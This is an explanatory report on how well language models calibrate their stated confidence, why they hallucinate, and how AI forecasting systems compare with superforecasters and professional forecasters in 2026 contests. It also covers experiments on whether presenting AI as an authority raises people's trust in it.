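Developers can partly correct a chatbot's miscalibrated confidence. To calculate calibration error, the usual measure, researchers group answers into bands by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports that using a small pretrained model to guide adjustments to GPT-4o's confidence cut its calibration error from 21 percentage points to 7.

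### Stated percentages in 2026

The best recent models can do well at putting a number on their confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Some questions were impossible to answer without special knowledge, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Each model had to choose an option and state the chance that its answer was right.

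Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had a Brier score of 0.103, slightly better than a human volunteer who scored 0.105 with internet access and one minute per question. Someone who guessed at random and always stated 25 per cent would score 0.1875. Five of the models did worse than that, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which scored 0.367.

The Brier score also depends on how many answers are right, so it doesn't measure calibration alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7 per cent of the questions correctly and the volunteer only 70.5 per cent, yet their scores were almost equal. The volunteer must have been better at judging which answers were doubtful. But one volunteer is too small a sample to represent people in general.

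Results on other tasks are less reassuring. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98 per cent confidence on average but was right about 82 per cent of the time, while Claude Fable 5 was better calibrated. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), both GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were much worse calibrated on logic problems than on trivia. Working through the logic problems raised Sonnet's calibration error from 34 to 47 percentage points.

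The largest gap comes from research mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, let ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved conjectures from geometric analysis. The model had to state its chance of settling each one, and it could include only those where it put that chance at 50 per cent or more. After removing problems that were badly stated or already solved, they had 87 left. The model then spent almost three weeks on the list:

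| Stated chance of success | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 |

The model's probabilities implied that it would solve about 54 problems, but it solved nine. Solving nine open conjectures is remarkable, but the forecasts were terrible. Their Brier score was 0.351, where lower is better, and giving every problem a 50 per cent chance would have scored 0.25.

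The numbers were still useful for ranking problems. About 71 per cent of the time, a problem the model solved had a higher stated chance than one it failed to solve. A mathematician with time for only a few problems would have done better by starting with the highest-rated ones.

With 87 cases, the success rate of 10.3 per cent has a margin of error from 5.5 to 18.5 per cent. That range is wide, but all of it is far below the average forecast of 61.7 per cent. The design probably exaggerates the model's general overconfidence, however, because the model chose the problems itself, and any selection of the tasks that look easiest will include some that are harder than they look.

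### Why models guess

In AI research, a hallucination is a plausible falsehood produced by a model. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, with an instruction to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different wrong dates.

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, trace such errors partly to pretraining. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. A well-calibrated base model might spread its probability over all 365 dates, but the software still outputs only one, in a sentence that reads just like one about Einstein's birthday. A model with well-calibrated token probabilities can therefore still state a falsehood confidently. They estimate that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, a base model will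 get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

Post-training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" instead. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to compare models discourage this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so even guessing a birthday at random, with a 1 in 365 chance, scores higher on average than not answering.

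A penalty for errors changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs 3 points, the average score from answering is *p* − 3 × (1 − *p*):

- At 70 per cent confidence, it is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so the model should admit that it doesn't know.
- At 80 per cent, it is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so it should answer.

The break-even point is 75 per cent. In general, a penalty of *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) makes answering worthwhile only when confidence is above *t*, so a threshold of 90 per cent requires a penalty of 9 points.

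Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. The first responds "I don't know" to the other 40. The second guesses, and gets 10 of them right and 30 wrong. Under ordinary marking, the second model wins by 70 points to 60. With a 3-point penalty for each wrong answer, it scores 70 − 90 = −20, while the first still scores 60.

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined marked answers as either right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". They want the main benchmarks to state a confidence threshold in the instructions and penalise wrong answers to match. They think adding a few hallucination tests would not be enough, because developers would still compete on the main benchmarks.

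The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it doesn't measure how much benchmarks contribute to the problem. Human raters who prefer confident answers could have a similar effect, and a developer can penalise errors in its own training however public benchmarks score them. The researchers also reject the idea that hallucination is inevitable. A system that looked up answers in a fixed list and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, though it could answer only the questions on that list.

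Confident errors were still common in late 2026. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75 per cent of the wrong answers expressed no doubt. Answers with a hedge were wrong 64 per cent of the time, so a hedge is a useful warning, but answers without one were still wrong 40 per cent of the time. Some questions left out a detail that the model needed, and only 27 of the 471 attempts to answer them mentioned the missing detail or said what the model had assumed.

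### Do the numbers fit together?

Readers can catch some bad forecasts without waiting for the outcome. If a chatbot gives a 70 per cent chance that the council will approve the bridge in time and, in a separate conversation, a 45 per cent chance that it won't, the two add up to 115 per cent instead of 100, so at least one must be wrong.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues ran this check and nine others on the models of the time. They counted a pair of forecasts as a failure if it was at least as inconsistent as giving 50 per cent to an event and 60 per cent to its opposite. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed on more than half of the pairs.

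Newer models do much better on simple versions of the check. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on short invented scenarios. For every model, probabilities that should have added up to 100 per cent typically came within 2 percentage points of it. But the scenarios supplied all the evidence, which makes them easier than Paleka's questions about real events.

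Potash's main test was harder. In one scenario, a newspaper reports that a textile plant won't close, and the model has to judge from other evidence whether the newspaper is careful or careless. The correct probabilities are:

- 25.8 per cent that the newspaper is careful, in which case the plant has an 11.4 per cent chance of closing
- 74.2 per cent that it is careless, in which case the chance is 37.4 per cent

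The overall chance of closure must then be 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374, or about 31 per cent. Potash asked for each probability separately and checked whether the model's direct answer matched the one implied by its other answers. The average gap was below 2 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, but it was larger for several other models, and some of these larger gaps persisted when Potash reworded the question. In every model, answers with large gaps tended to be further from the truth.

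Another way to measure inconsistency is to imagine betting against the model. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models about the next day's return on a stock, with each question in a separate session. One model gave a 40.00 per cent chance of a small fall, 38.33 per cent of a small rise, and 81.67 per cent of one or the other. The first two add up to only 78.33 per cent. Someone could buy a bet that pays $1 on each of the first two for a total of 78.33 cents, sell a similar bet on the combination for 81.67 cents, and keep the difference of about 3 cents whatever the stock did. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book.

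The guaranteed profit per dollar staked also shows how far at least one of the probabilities must move to make the whole set consistent. On average this was 0.2 percentage points for the best model, GPT-OSS-120B, and 20 points for the worst, Mistral Small 3.2. Even GPT-OSS-120B became much less consistent when the question included an irrelevant remark. A user's comment that "my gut says the probability is around 70%" was among the most harmful, but a mention of having had coffee that morning also reduced consistency.

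Asking GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 possible events at once almost eliminated the inconsistency. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) proposes a related remedy for conflicting election forecasts, combining the evidence behind two of them and reasoning about it together. One forecast might rest on how a party chooses its candidate and the other on the state of the economy.

Consistent forecasts can still be bad. A model that answers 50 per cent to everything always passes the check on an event and its opposite. Paleka and colleagues found that more consistent models tended to be more accurate, but adjusting a model's forecasts to make them consistent did not reliably improve accuracy.

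### Reading a single percentage

A user who sees "70 per cent" for the bridge can reasonably infer that the model rates approval as more likely than not. If the same chatbot gives another council's bridge 40 per cent, the first is probably more likely to win approval, because the order of stated percentages is often correct even when the percentages themselves are far too high. The user can't conclude that about 70 of 100 such bridges would win approval unless somebody has tested that model on similar questions. Where test results exist, they are a better guide than the stated percentage. For the open conjectures, 3 of the 17 cases with a stated chance of 70 to 79 per cent were successes.

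Small differences between the percentages a chatbot gives mean very little. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that 91 per cent of the confidence figures from models without step-by-step reasoning were multiples of 5, as were 61 per cent of those from reasoning models. If a chatbot gives one plan a 75 per cent chance of success and another 70, that is no reason to prefer the first.

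The user can also open a new conversation and ask for the chance that the council will *not* approve the bridge, without mentioning the first answer or any guess of their own. If the reply is 60 per cent, neither figure is safe to use. If it is 30 per cent, the forecast has passed only a weak test. Repeating the original question is an even weaker test. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer all five times to 95 per cent of Andrews and Sarkar's questions, including many where its answers contradicted each other.

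## How well can AI systems forecast events in 2026?

The best AI systems now forecast about as accurately as the best people on questions that settle within a few months. Most of the evidence comes from public contests in which people and AI systems forecast things like an election result or a company's quarterly sales. The leading systems are generally not ordinary chatbots, and both they and the best human forecasters are far from infallible.

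### How an AI forecaster works

Most AI forecasters are language models inside a scaffold, software that directs how the model searches, works through steps and combines answers. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander tried one at the invitation of its maker, the start-up FutureSearch. He asked how likely the rate of colds was to halve by 2040, because some Silicon Valley philanthropists had just started a project to end respiratory infections.

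Within two minutes the system had read 16 websites and started three subagents, which are extra model runs that each research part of the question. After five minutes, at a cost of $8, it gave a probability of 7 per cent and cited 212 sources. It explained that several difficult things would all have to go right. More than 200 viruses cause colds, the project's own plan was to start selling products in five to seven years at the earliest, and people may not bother with regular nasal sprays for a mild illness. The United States also doesn't routinely count colds, so even a real halving might be hard to prove.

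A rival system from the start-up Preseen gave 8.8 per cent. A human superforecaster, someone with a proven record among the most accurate forecasters in tournaments, gave 5 to 10 per cent, depending on how one interpreted an ambiguity in the question. The agreement is encouraging but doesn't show that any of the forecasts is right. All three forecasters had access to the same public information, and nobody can check the answer until 2040.

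Other scaffolds work in a similar way. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* outlines the one built by the company Cassi AI:

1. The system splits the question into smaller ones and writes search queries.
2. It retrieves recent material and discards whatever is irrelevant or out of date.
3. Several language models each make a forecast.
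4. Another model reads their reasoning and produces the final probability.

The forecasting website Metaculus uses a much simpler design to compare language models. Its bots search the news, forecast five times with the same prompt and combine the results. Before each forecast, the model must write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer. The prompt also includes a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. That is sound advice for these contests, since the answer was no for 67 per cent of the yes-or-no questions in the spring 2026 tournament.

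Combining forecasts helps because separate attempts make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. Metaculus' *FutureEval* reports that most winning developers also correct their final probabilities for past miscalibration and cap them, so that one confident mistake can't ruin their score for the season. It estimates that good scaffolding improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models, but only if the developer starts with a strong model. The best of Metaculus's simple bots came 18th out of 173 in spring 2026, so someone who asks a plain chatbot the same question will probably get a somewhat worse forecast than the headlines suggest.

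### Likely parity on ForecastBench

ForecastBench is an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is the psychologist Philip Tetlock. He became known for a 2005 book showing that political experts forecast barely better than chance, and later for identifying the superforecasters who did much better.

Half of ForecastBench's questions come from data series, such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half come from forecasting sites and prediction markets, where people bet on events. If a contract that pays $1 when an event happens trades at 36 cents, the price implies that the event has about a 36 per cent chance of happening.

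In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was the closest. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41 per cent of the time. For the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14 to 16 per cent. Researchers usually claim a difference only when this figure is below 5 per cent, so the results leave open whether these systems and superforecasters differ in accuracy.

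Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions. The institute considers these a better test of judgement because many of them concern one-off events, while the data questions reward looking up a lot of figures. However, the two categories overlap. *Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, points out that one of the institute's examples of a market question was whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

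### How far is 69 from an oracle?

ForecastBench converts the Brier score into an index that is easier to read. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, gives the formula:

index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

Always answering 50 per cent gives a Brier score of 0.25. The square root of that is 0.5, so the index is 50. An infallible oracle has a Brier score of 0 and an index of 100. The other index figures here come from Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*:

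| Forecaster | Index | Equivalent Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers 50 per cent | 50 | 0.25 |
| Language models without special tuning | just over 61 | about 0.15 |
| Ordinary people | 62.8 | 0.14 |
| Best specialised AI systems | 68.8 | 0.097 |
| Superforecasters | 68.9 | 0.097 |
| Infallible oracle | 100 | 0 |

Harford explains that a forecaster would score 68.9 by giving a 68.9 per cent chance to events that all happened and a 31.1 per cent chance to events that all failed to happen. A more realistic way to score about 69 is to give every event a chance of either 89 or 11 per cent and be perfectly calibrated. That sounds more impressive, but the less likely outcome still happens about once in every nine questions.

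On either reading, superforecasters and the best AI systems are closer to a forecaster who always answers 50% than to an oracle. But 100 is not a realistic target, because some of the error is irreducible, and nobody knows how much of the gap between 69 and 100 is due to that error.

The index is also a poor measure of change over time, because ForecastBench adjusts the underlying Brier scores for question difficulty and recalculates the scale as new questions come in. Dominus shows that the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had not changed since 2024.

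### A human score from 2024

The most obvious weakness of the comparison is that its 39 superforecasters answered ForecastBench's questions only once, in July 2024. The AI systems of 2026 answered different, later questions, so the institute has to estimate how hard each set was. It acknowledges that this extrapolation "grows less reliable over time".

Good Judgment adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and had little chance to update their forecasts. They normally discuss a question and revise their answers, and research from the original superforecasting project found that teams consistently beat individuals. The benchmark may therefore understate what a good human team can do.

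Dominus checked whether the superforecasters had been given an unusually easy or hard mix of market questions and found that correcting for it would barely change their score, but this doesn't address the point about teams. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December. Good Judgment argues that another one-off round would only "reset the clock", and would prefer a continuing contest in which people can update their forecasts and decision-makers choose the questions.

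### How much comes from the market price?

Another objection is that ForecastBench's organisers gave both human and AI entrants the market's price on each market question, taken from ten days before the forecast was due. An entrant could do well just by repeating that price. Good Judgment notes that the forecasts of one earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it received, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship.

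Dominus calculated that a forecaster who submitted the market price unchanged would have had an index of about 70.9 on market questions in August 2026, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi's system. Of 527 AI and human entries with enough settled questions to test, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market price they had been given.

The institute's own simple models did much better on market questions when they were given the market price. Their median index was 51.5 without the price, hardly better than always answering 50 per cent, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored higher still.

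None of the 527 entries clearly beat the price once Dominus allowed for the number of tests, since a few entries in a field that large will look good by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Dominus considers it fair to test these two separately because other people had singled them out before the analysis, and in those tests both beat the price by more than chance would easily explain.

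The superforecasters had the same market prices, so the prices gave the AI systems no unfair advantage. Some superforecasters used them openly, including one who wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." But the institute's claim of parity on market questions is weaker evidence of how well AI systems forecast when there is no market, such as when a manager wants to know whether a supplier will deliver on time.

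The Financial Times tested an AI system on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. According to Good Judgment, the system matched the market but did not beat it, and in explaining an April 2026 forecast, it wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers".

Good Judgment presents its own forecasters as better at noticing when a market is wrong. Its *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares their forecasts with prices on Polymarket, a prediction market, for 16 races on the day before the election. The superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.086 and Polymarket 0.101, where lower is better. These scores assume that the Democrat wins the undecided race in Alaska.

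The superforecasters' lead over Polymarket is real but fragile. About two-fifths of it comes from Iowa, where they gave the winning Democrat a 52 per cent chance and Polymarket gave 43 per cent. Much of the rest comes from Ohio and Michigan, where the superforecasters were also more confident in the Democrats who won. One correct judgement about the national mood could explain all three. The comparison didn't include an AI system, so it shows only that people can sometimes improve on a market price.

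### Bots against professionals

Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by having people and bots answer the same questions in the same season. In its spring 2026 tournament, bots answered 297 questions, including how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by 15 March. Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus calls Pros and chooses for their past accuracy, answered 99 of them.

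The Pros had three days per question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts, which partly addresses Good Judgment's complaint about people working alone. The bots had to answer in the final 90 minutes and couldn't see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus picked the ten best bots using only questions the Pros didn't answer, so that luck on the shared questions couldn't help a bot get onto the team. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

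For each question, Metaculus divides the probability that the bots gave to the actual outcome by the probability that the Pros gave it, takes the natural logarithm and multiplies by 100. Suppose the bots give an event 60 per cent and the Pros give it 70:

- If it happens, the score is 100 × ln(0.60 ÷ 0.70), or about −15.
- If it doesn't, the score is 100 × ln(0.40 ÷ 0.30), or about +29.

A negative average means that the Pros did better. The results so far are:

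| Season | Bot team's average score | Statistically significant lead for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

On a yes-or-no question, the bots would score −20 if they gave 57 per cent to something that happened and the Pros gave it 70 per cent. They would score −0.26 if they gave it 69.8 per cent against the Pros' 70. Metaculus calculates that chance would produce a lead as large as the Pros' in spring 2025 in only about one in 100,000 tournaments between equally good teams. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer 2026 result, which means that if the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than nine times in ten.

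AI systems' improvement between 2025 and 2026 is hard to dismiss. Good Judgment was still citing a Metaculus statement that Pros had led every contest "by a large margin", but that describes the earlier rounds, not the two in 2026. It is less certain that AI systems now equal the Pros. With only 99 shared questions in spring, the margin of error ran from −4.87 to +2.37, so either side could have a modest lead.

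The Pros also look better as individuals than as a team. In summer 2026, four of the ten Pros beat every bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring. A team of all 274 bots that entered in summer scored −12.08 against the Pros, so the claim that AI forecasts as well as professionals is true only of a small group of well-built systems.

### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup, which has about fifty questions a season, attracts more publicity because it ranks people and bots together. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and one of Preseen's bots came third. Astral Codex Ten reported during the summer Cup that forecasters on Metaculus gave a bot only a 15 per cent chance of winning it.

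Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) describes a bot's win in the Cup as the first by an AI, and AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places.

Luck strongly affects rankings based on only fifty questions, as the turnover near the top shows. Midway through the summer, only two people and two AI systems from the spring top ten were still there, and the bot Preseen-Chestnut had fallen to 40th place. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. The next Cup, which runs until 1 January 2027 (Metaculus, 2026), will show whether bots can stay at the top.

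De Neufville, a skilled forecaster, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He changed his mind partly because he had overrated judgement that is hard to put into numbers. He now thinks people often rely on it because a full analysis would take too long. An AI system can do that analysis. For one Cup question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government documents, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. It also has flaws a person wouldn't have, such as being unable to read some web pages.

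### Fortunes on prediction markets

Start-ups have made much bolder claims about their financial returns. A founder told Alexander that his company's AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. FutureSearch claimed to be beating the stock market by 25 per cent.

Selection may explain some of these successes, because people whose bots lost their savings are less likely to tell a journalist. At fair odds, no betting strategy gives anyone a better chance than about 1 in 57,000 of turning $35 into $2 million, so luck is a poor explanation unless a huge number of people tried. Beating the stock market by 25 per cent is far less unusual, and if a few dozen start-ups trade with AI, one or two may well do it by luck. Alexander believed the founders in both cases but published no trading records.

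Even real profits don't show that an AI forecasts better than the best people. Astral Codex Ten suggests that top human forecasters can probably beat these markets too, but need hours to find a badly priced bet and can put only a few thousand dollars into it before the price corrects. An AI can search hundreds of markets every week. If so, the AI's profit comes largely from speed and persistence. The Kalshi founder didn't expect to repeat his success, because his AI had already taken most of the easy money and similar systems were now competing for the rest.

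Many people in this debate have a financial interest in it. Preseen, FutureSearch and Mantic sell AI forecasts, Good Judgment sells human ones, and Metaculus hires out its Pros. De Neufville works with Preseen. This is a good reason to give more weight to contests with public questions and forecasts fixed in advance than to anyone's account of their own trading or client work.

### Will AI pull ahead?

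Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote *AI Snake Oil*, have predicted that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They think most of the remaining error is irreducible and that good human forecasters are already near the limit. Astral Codex Ten takes the opposite view seriously because Metaculus's scores for new models have been rising by about 0.9 points a month, with no sign of stopping.

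The 2026 results fit both predictions, though the two sides agree on what would count as evidence. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the bots should now level off near the Pros, but if the trend continues, they should be clearly ahead by the end of 2027.

Ordinary chatbots are also catching up. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimates that they are about six months behind the specialised systems and expects them to match top human forecasters by the end of 2026.

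### Questions that nobody has tested well

Most questions in forecasting contests have a clear answer within a few months, because organisers need results to score. Many of the questions people care about most take longer to settle or never get a clear answer.

A conditional forecast estimates how likely one event is if another happens, such as a stock-market crash if the Democrats win the next election. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems around late 2025, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Researchers whom Alexander consulted a year later thought the systems had improved but were probably still worse than top superforecasters. A better test was under way.

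Even a correct conditional forecast may not help people decide how to vote. A bad economy might lead voters to elect the Democrats and then continue after the election. A crash would then be more likely "if the Democrats win", even though electing them didn't cause it. Voters need a causal forecast, but no one can observe what would have happened under the other party.

The institute's solution is to use Freeciv, a computer game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play the rest many times to observe the effect that an AI was supposed to predict. This should show whether AI systems can distinguish the two kinds of question, though a game is much simpler than an economy.

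Human and AI forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated progress in AI itself, according to Alexander. In summer 2026, they gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, before the end of the year, and it solved one within months. Repeated misses in the same direction suggest a bias, though any single miss could be chance.

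Long-range forecasts may be the hardest to test, because a system that answers a question about 2040 will be obsolete long before anyone can check the answer. Alexander met this problem when he asked about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, enforced by checks on data centres. FutureSearch gave the treaty a 1 per cent chance and Preseen gave it 2.2 per cent. His own movement was putting much money and effort into such a treaty, and he decided that the question was probably outside what these systems are good at. He admitted that dismissing the forecasts looked bad. His reason is fair, but it applies equally to long-range forecasts that he likes.

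Forecasts published in advance can be checked later. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) gives probabilities and reasoning from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch alongside forecasts from experts and the Metaculus community. Readers can filter the questions by time horizon and see which have been settled.

### What people learn by forecasting

Harford shares Véliz's concern about who controls predictions. He also argues that forecasts are often valuable because of the work that goes into them, which better accuracy wouldn't replace. He compares getting a forecast from an AI to having a chatbot write an essay. The essay may be excellent, but the person has missed the thinking that drafting it would have required. Scenario planning is useful in a similar way, because it makes experts and decision-makers think through unlikely possibilities together. Tetlock and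 his colleagues have also found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation.

de Neufville sees an opportunity in the same problem. A single probability was never much use to decision-makers, he argues, because they also need to know why something is likely and what would change it. A human team is usually too slow and expensive to answer a long list of follow-up questions, while an AI system can do it in an afternoon. The charity behind the colds project could ask how much the 7 per cent would rise with twice the budget, or with a vaccine instead of a nasal spray. Those are conditional questions, though, and AI systems have yet to show that they answer them as well as the ones in the contests.

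## Does presenting AI as an authority make people trust it more?

Presenting AI as an authority sometimes makes people trust it more, but by less than the marketing might suggest. In experiments, the way AI is described can change what people believe about it while having little effect on whether they follow its answers. How a chatbot words its answers seems to matter more.

This question is hard to answer partly because researchers measure trust in different ways. They may ask people to rate their trust in a system or say whether they would use it, or they may observe whether people accept its answers. Someone can rate a chatbot as untrustworthy and still copy its answer, so only the last method can reveal overreliance, which means following a system's output more than its accuracy warrants.

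### Machines, tools and companions

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, tested descriptions of language models directly. In November 2024 they randomly assigned 470 American adults, none with a background in computing, to watch one of three short videos or no video. The videos had the same narrator and similar graphics, but different messages:

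- The machine video explained how a model predicts the next word.
- The tool video listed uses for language models and gave tips on wording requests.
- The companion video compared talking to a model with talking to a close friend, and ended by calling language models "social and intelligent beings".

The companion video made the grandest claims, and its viewers rated language models higher on average across 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or remembering things (2.76 out of 7, compared with 2.40 in the other groups). But they didn't trust the models' outputs more. Their trust averaged 4.31 out of 7, compared with 4.77 among viewers of the tool video.

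That gap of about half a point is the only reliable difference in trust that Chen and colleagues report. People who saw the machine video or no video fell in between, so it isn't clear whether the tool video raised trust, the companion video lowered it, or both. The tips in the tool video may have mattered more than the word "tool". Its viewers were more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted (5.39, against 4.70 with no video), and people may trust a product more when they think they know how to use it.

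Nine months later, the team tested behaviour in a new group of 604 people, who watched the same videos or none and answered eight hard factual questions with two options each. For each question, they saw a reply from a fictitious system called Theta. Half of the replies were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. One stated that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, and then that the area was completely closed to divers.

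Participants gave the same answer as Theta about 75 per cent of the time, and the video made almost no difference. Agreement across the four groups ranged from 74.4 per cent for the tool video to 76.6 per cent for the companion video, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People agreed with Theta at least as often when it was wrong as when it was right, presumably because the researchers had chosen questions that few people could answer unaided.

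Contradictions had a much larger effect. Across all participants, agreement fell from 85 per cent for consistent replies to 62 per cent for contradictory ones. Among people who had seen the machine video, it fell further, from 87 to 57 per cent. Learning how a model works may have made them more alert to contradictions. It didn't protect them from false replies that were consistent. Half of the consistent replies were false, but this group agreed with 87 per cent of all the consistent replies.

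The experiment measured the immediate effect of one video on how often people accepted answers to low-stakes trivia questions. Real users hear many conflicting messages about AI over months, and current chatbots are wrong much less often than Theta was. Still, if a five-minute video barely changes how often people accept an answer, a single word in an advertisement probably doesn't change it much either.

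### Predictions from AI and from the stars

*Super-Intelligence or Superstition?* (Lee, Amores and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing AI as a fortune teller. The 238 participants gave their date, hour and place of birth, took a short personality test and played an investment game with a virtual $10,000. Each then read three predictions about their future investing, one supposedly based on astrology, one on personality and one on AI.

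The predictions were actually generic. Half of the participants read that they were rational investors whose portfolios would do better than average, and the other half read that they were impulsive investors whose portfolios would do worse. Only the opening lines depended on the supposed source. The astrological version began with the Moon and Saturn, while the AI version described how AI "sifts through the noise to forecast your next move".

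People found the AI predictions fairly convincing, with an estimated validity rating of about 5.1 out of 7 when the predictions were flattering. Nearly the same text scored 0.66 points lower when it was attributed to astrology, which is good evidence that the source affects how convincing a prediction seems. However, predictions attributed to a personality test scored as well as those attributed to AI, so AI had no special authority. Flattery mattered more than the source, since unflattering predictions scored about 1.2 points lower for every source.

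People who found the astrological prediction more believable also tended to find the AI prediction more believable, the result that gave the paper its title. With other factors held constant, including the rating of the personality prediction, each extra point in the rating of the astrological prediction went with about 0.3 extra points for the AI prediction. People with stronger paranormal beliefs also rated the AI predictions higher. The team calls this "rational superstition", a faith in technology that depends more on intuition than on evidence.

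The correlation doesn't show that trusting an AI prediction is superstitious. All three predictions made the same claim about the same person, so someone who already thought of themselves as a careful investor had reason to agree with all of them. Flattery would also raise all three ratings, and Lee and colleagues don't list the version people received among their control variables. Some people also give higher numbers on every questionnaire. The researchers acknowledge this last problem, known as common method bias.

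The paranormal scale also covers belief in God, heaven and hell, along with horoscopes and superstitions about black cats. Participants' scores ranged from 15 to 95, and a 20-point difference in score went with a difference of only about 0.4 points in how valid the AI prediction seemed to them.

Participants also had some reason to believe the AI prediction. They had just played ten rounds of an investment game, and the researchers had falsely told them that the predictions were based on their choices in it. A real model could learn something about a person's attitude to risk from those choices, whereas nobody has shown that a birth date reveals it.

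More generally, a link between two beliefs is no evidence about whether either is true. People who trust weather forecasts might be more likely to read horoscopes, but that wouldn't make the forecasts less accurate.

### Do people trust AI because it seems magical?

Companies that sell "magic" tools might expect the word to work best on people who know little about AI. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) provides some support for this by showing that people who know less about AI tend to be more receptive to it. Most people expect the opposite. In the team's four opinion polls, 64 to 74 per cent of respondents guessed that people who know more about AI want to use it more. All 36 executives the team asked at a European insurance company said they would aim new AI products at customers who know more about the technology.

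The team's seven studies mostly found the opposite. In one, 1,006 Americans took a 25-question test about AI and then rated whether they would prefer a person or an AI to do five tasks, such as inventing a recipe or a funny story. For every ten more questions people answered correctly, their ratings were on average about one point closer to preferring the person on a seven-point scale. People with low scores were also more likely to agree that AI seems magical or "like wizardry". The team estimates that this sense of magic accounts for roughly 10% to 30% of the link between low knowledge and a preference for AI.

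But people can find AI magical without thinking it knows everything. In another study, with 1,000 people, those who knew less about AI were keener on AI products, even though they rated AI as less capable and feared it more. Wonder seems to have attracted them, rather than a belief in AI's accuracy. This doesn't fit oracle framing well, since an oracle's authority depends on people believing its answers.

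The pattern also depends on the task. People who knew less about AI were more willing to hand over tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as a sense of humour. But for tasks that need only abilities people expect of computers, such as calculation, people who knew more were keener to use AI. The team thinks this is because people aren't amazed when a computer does arithmetic.

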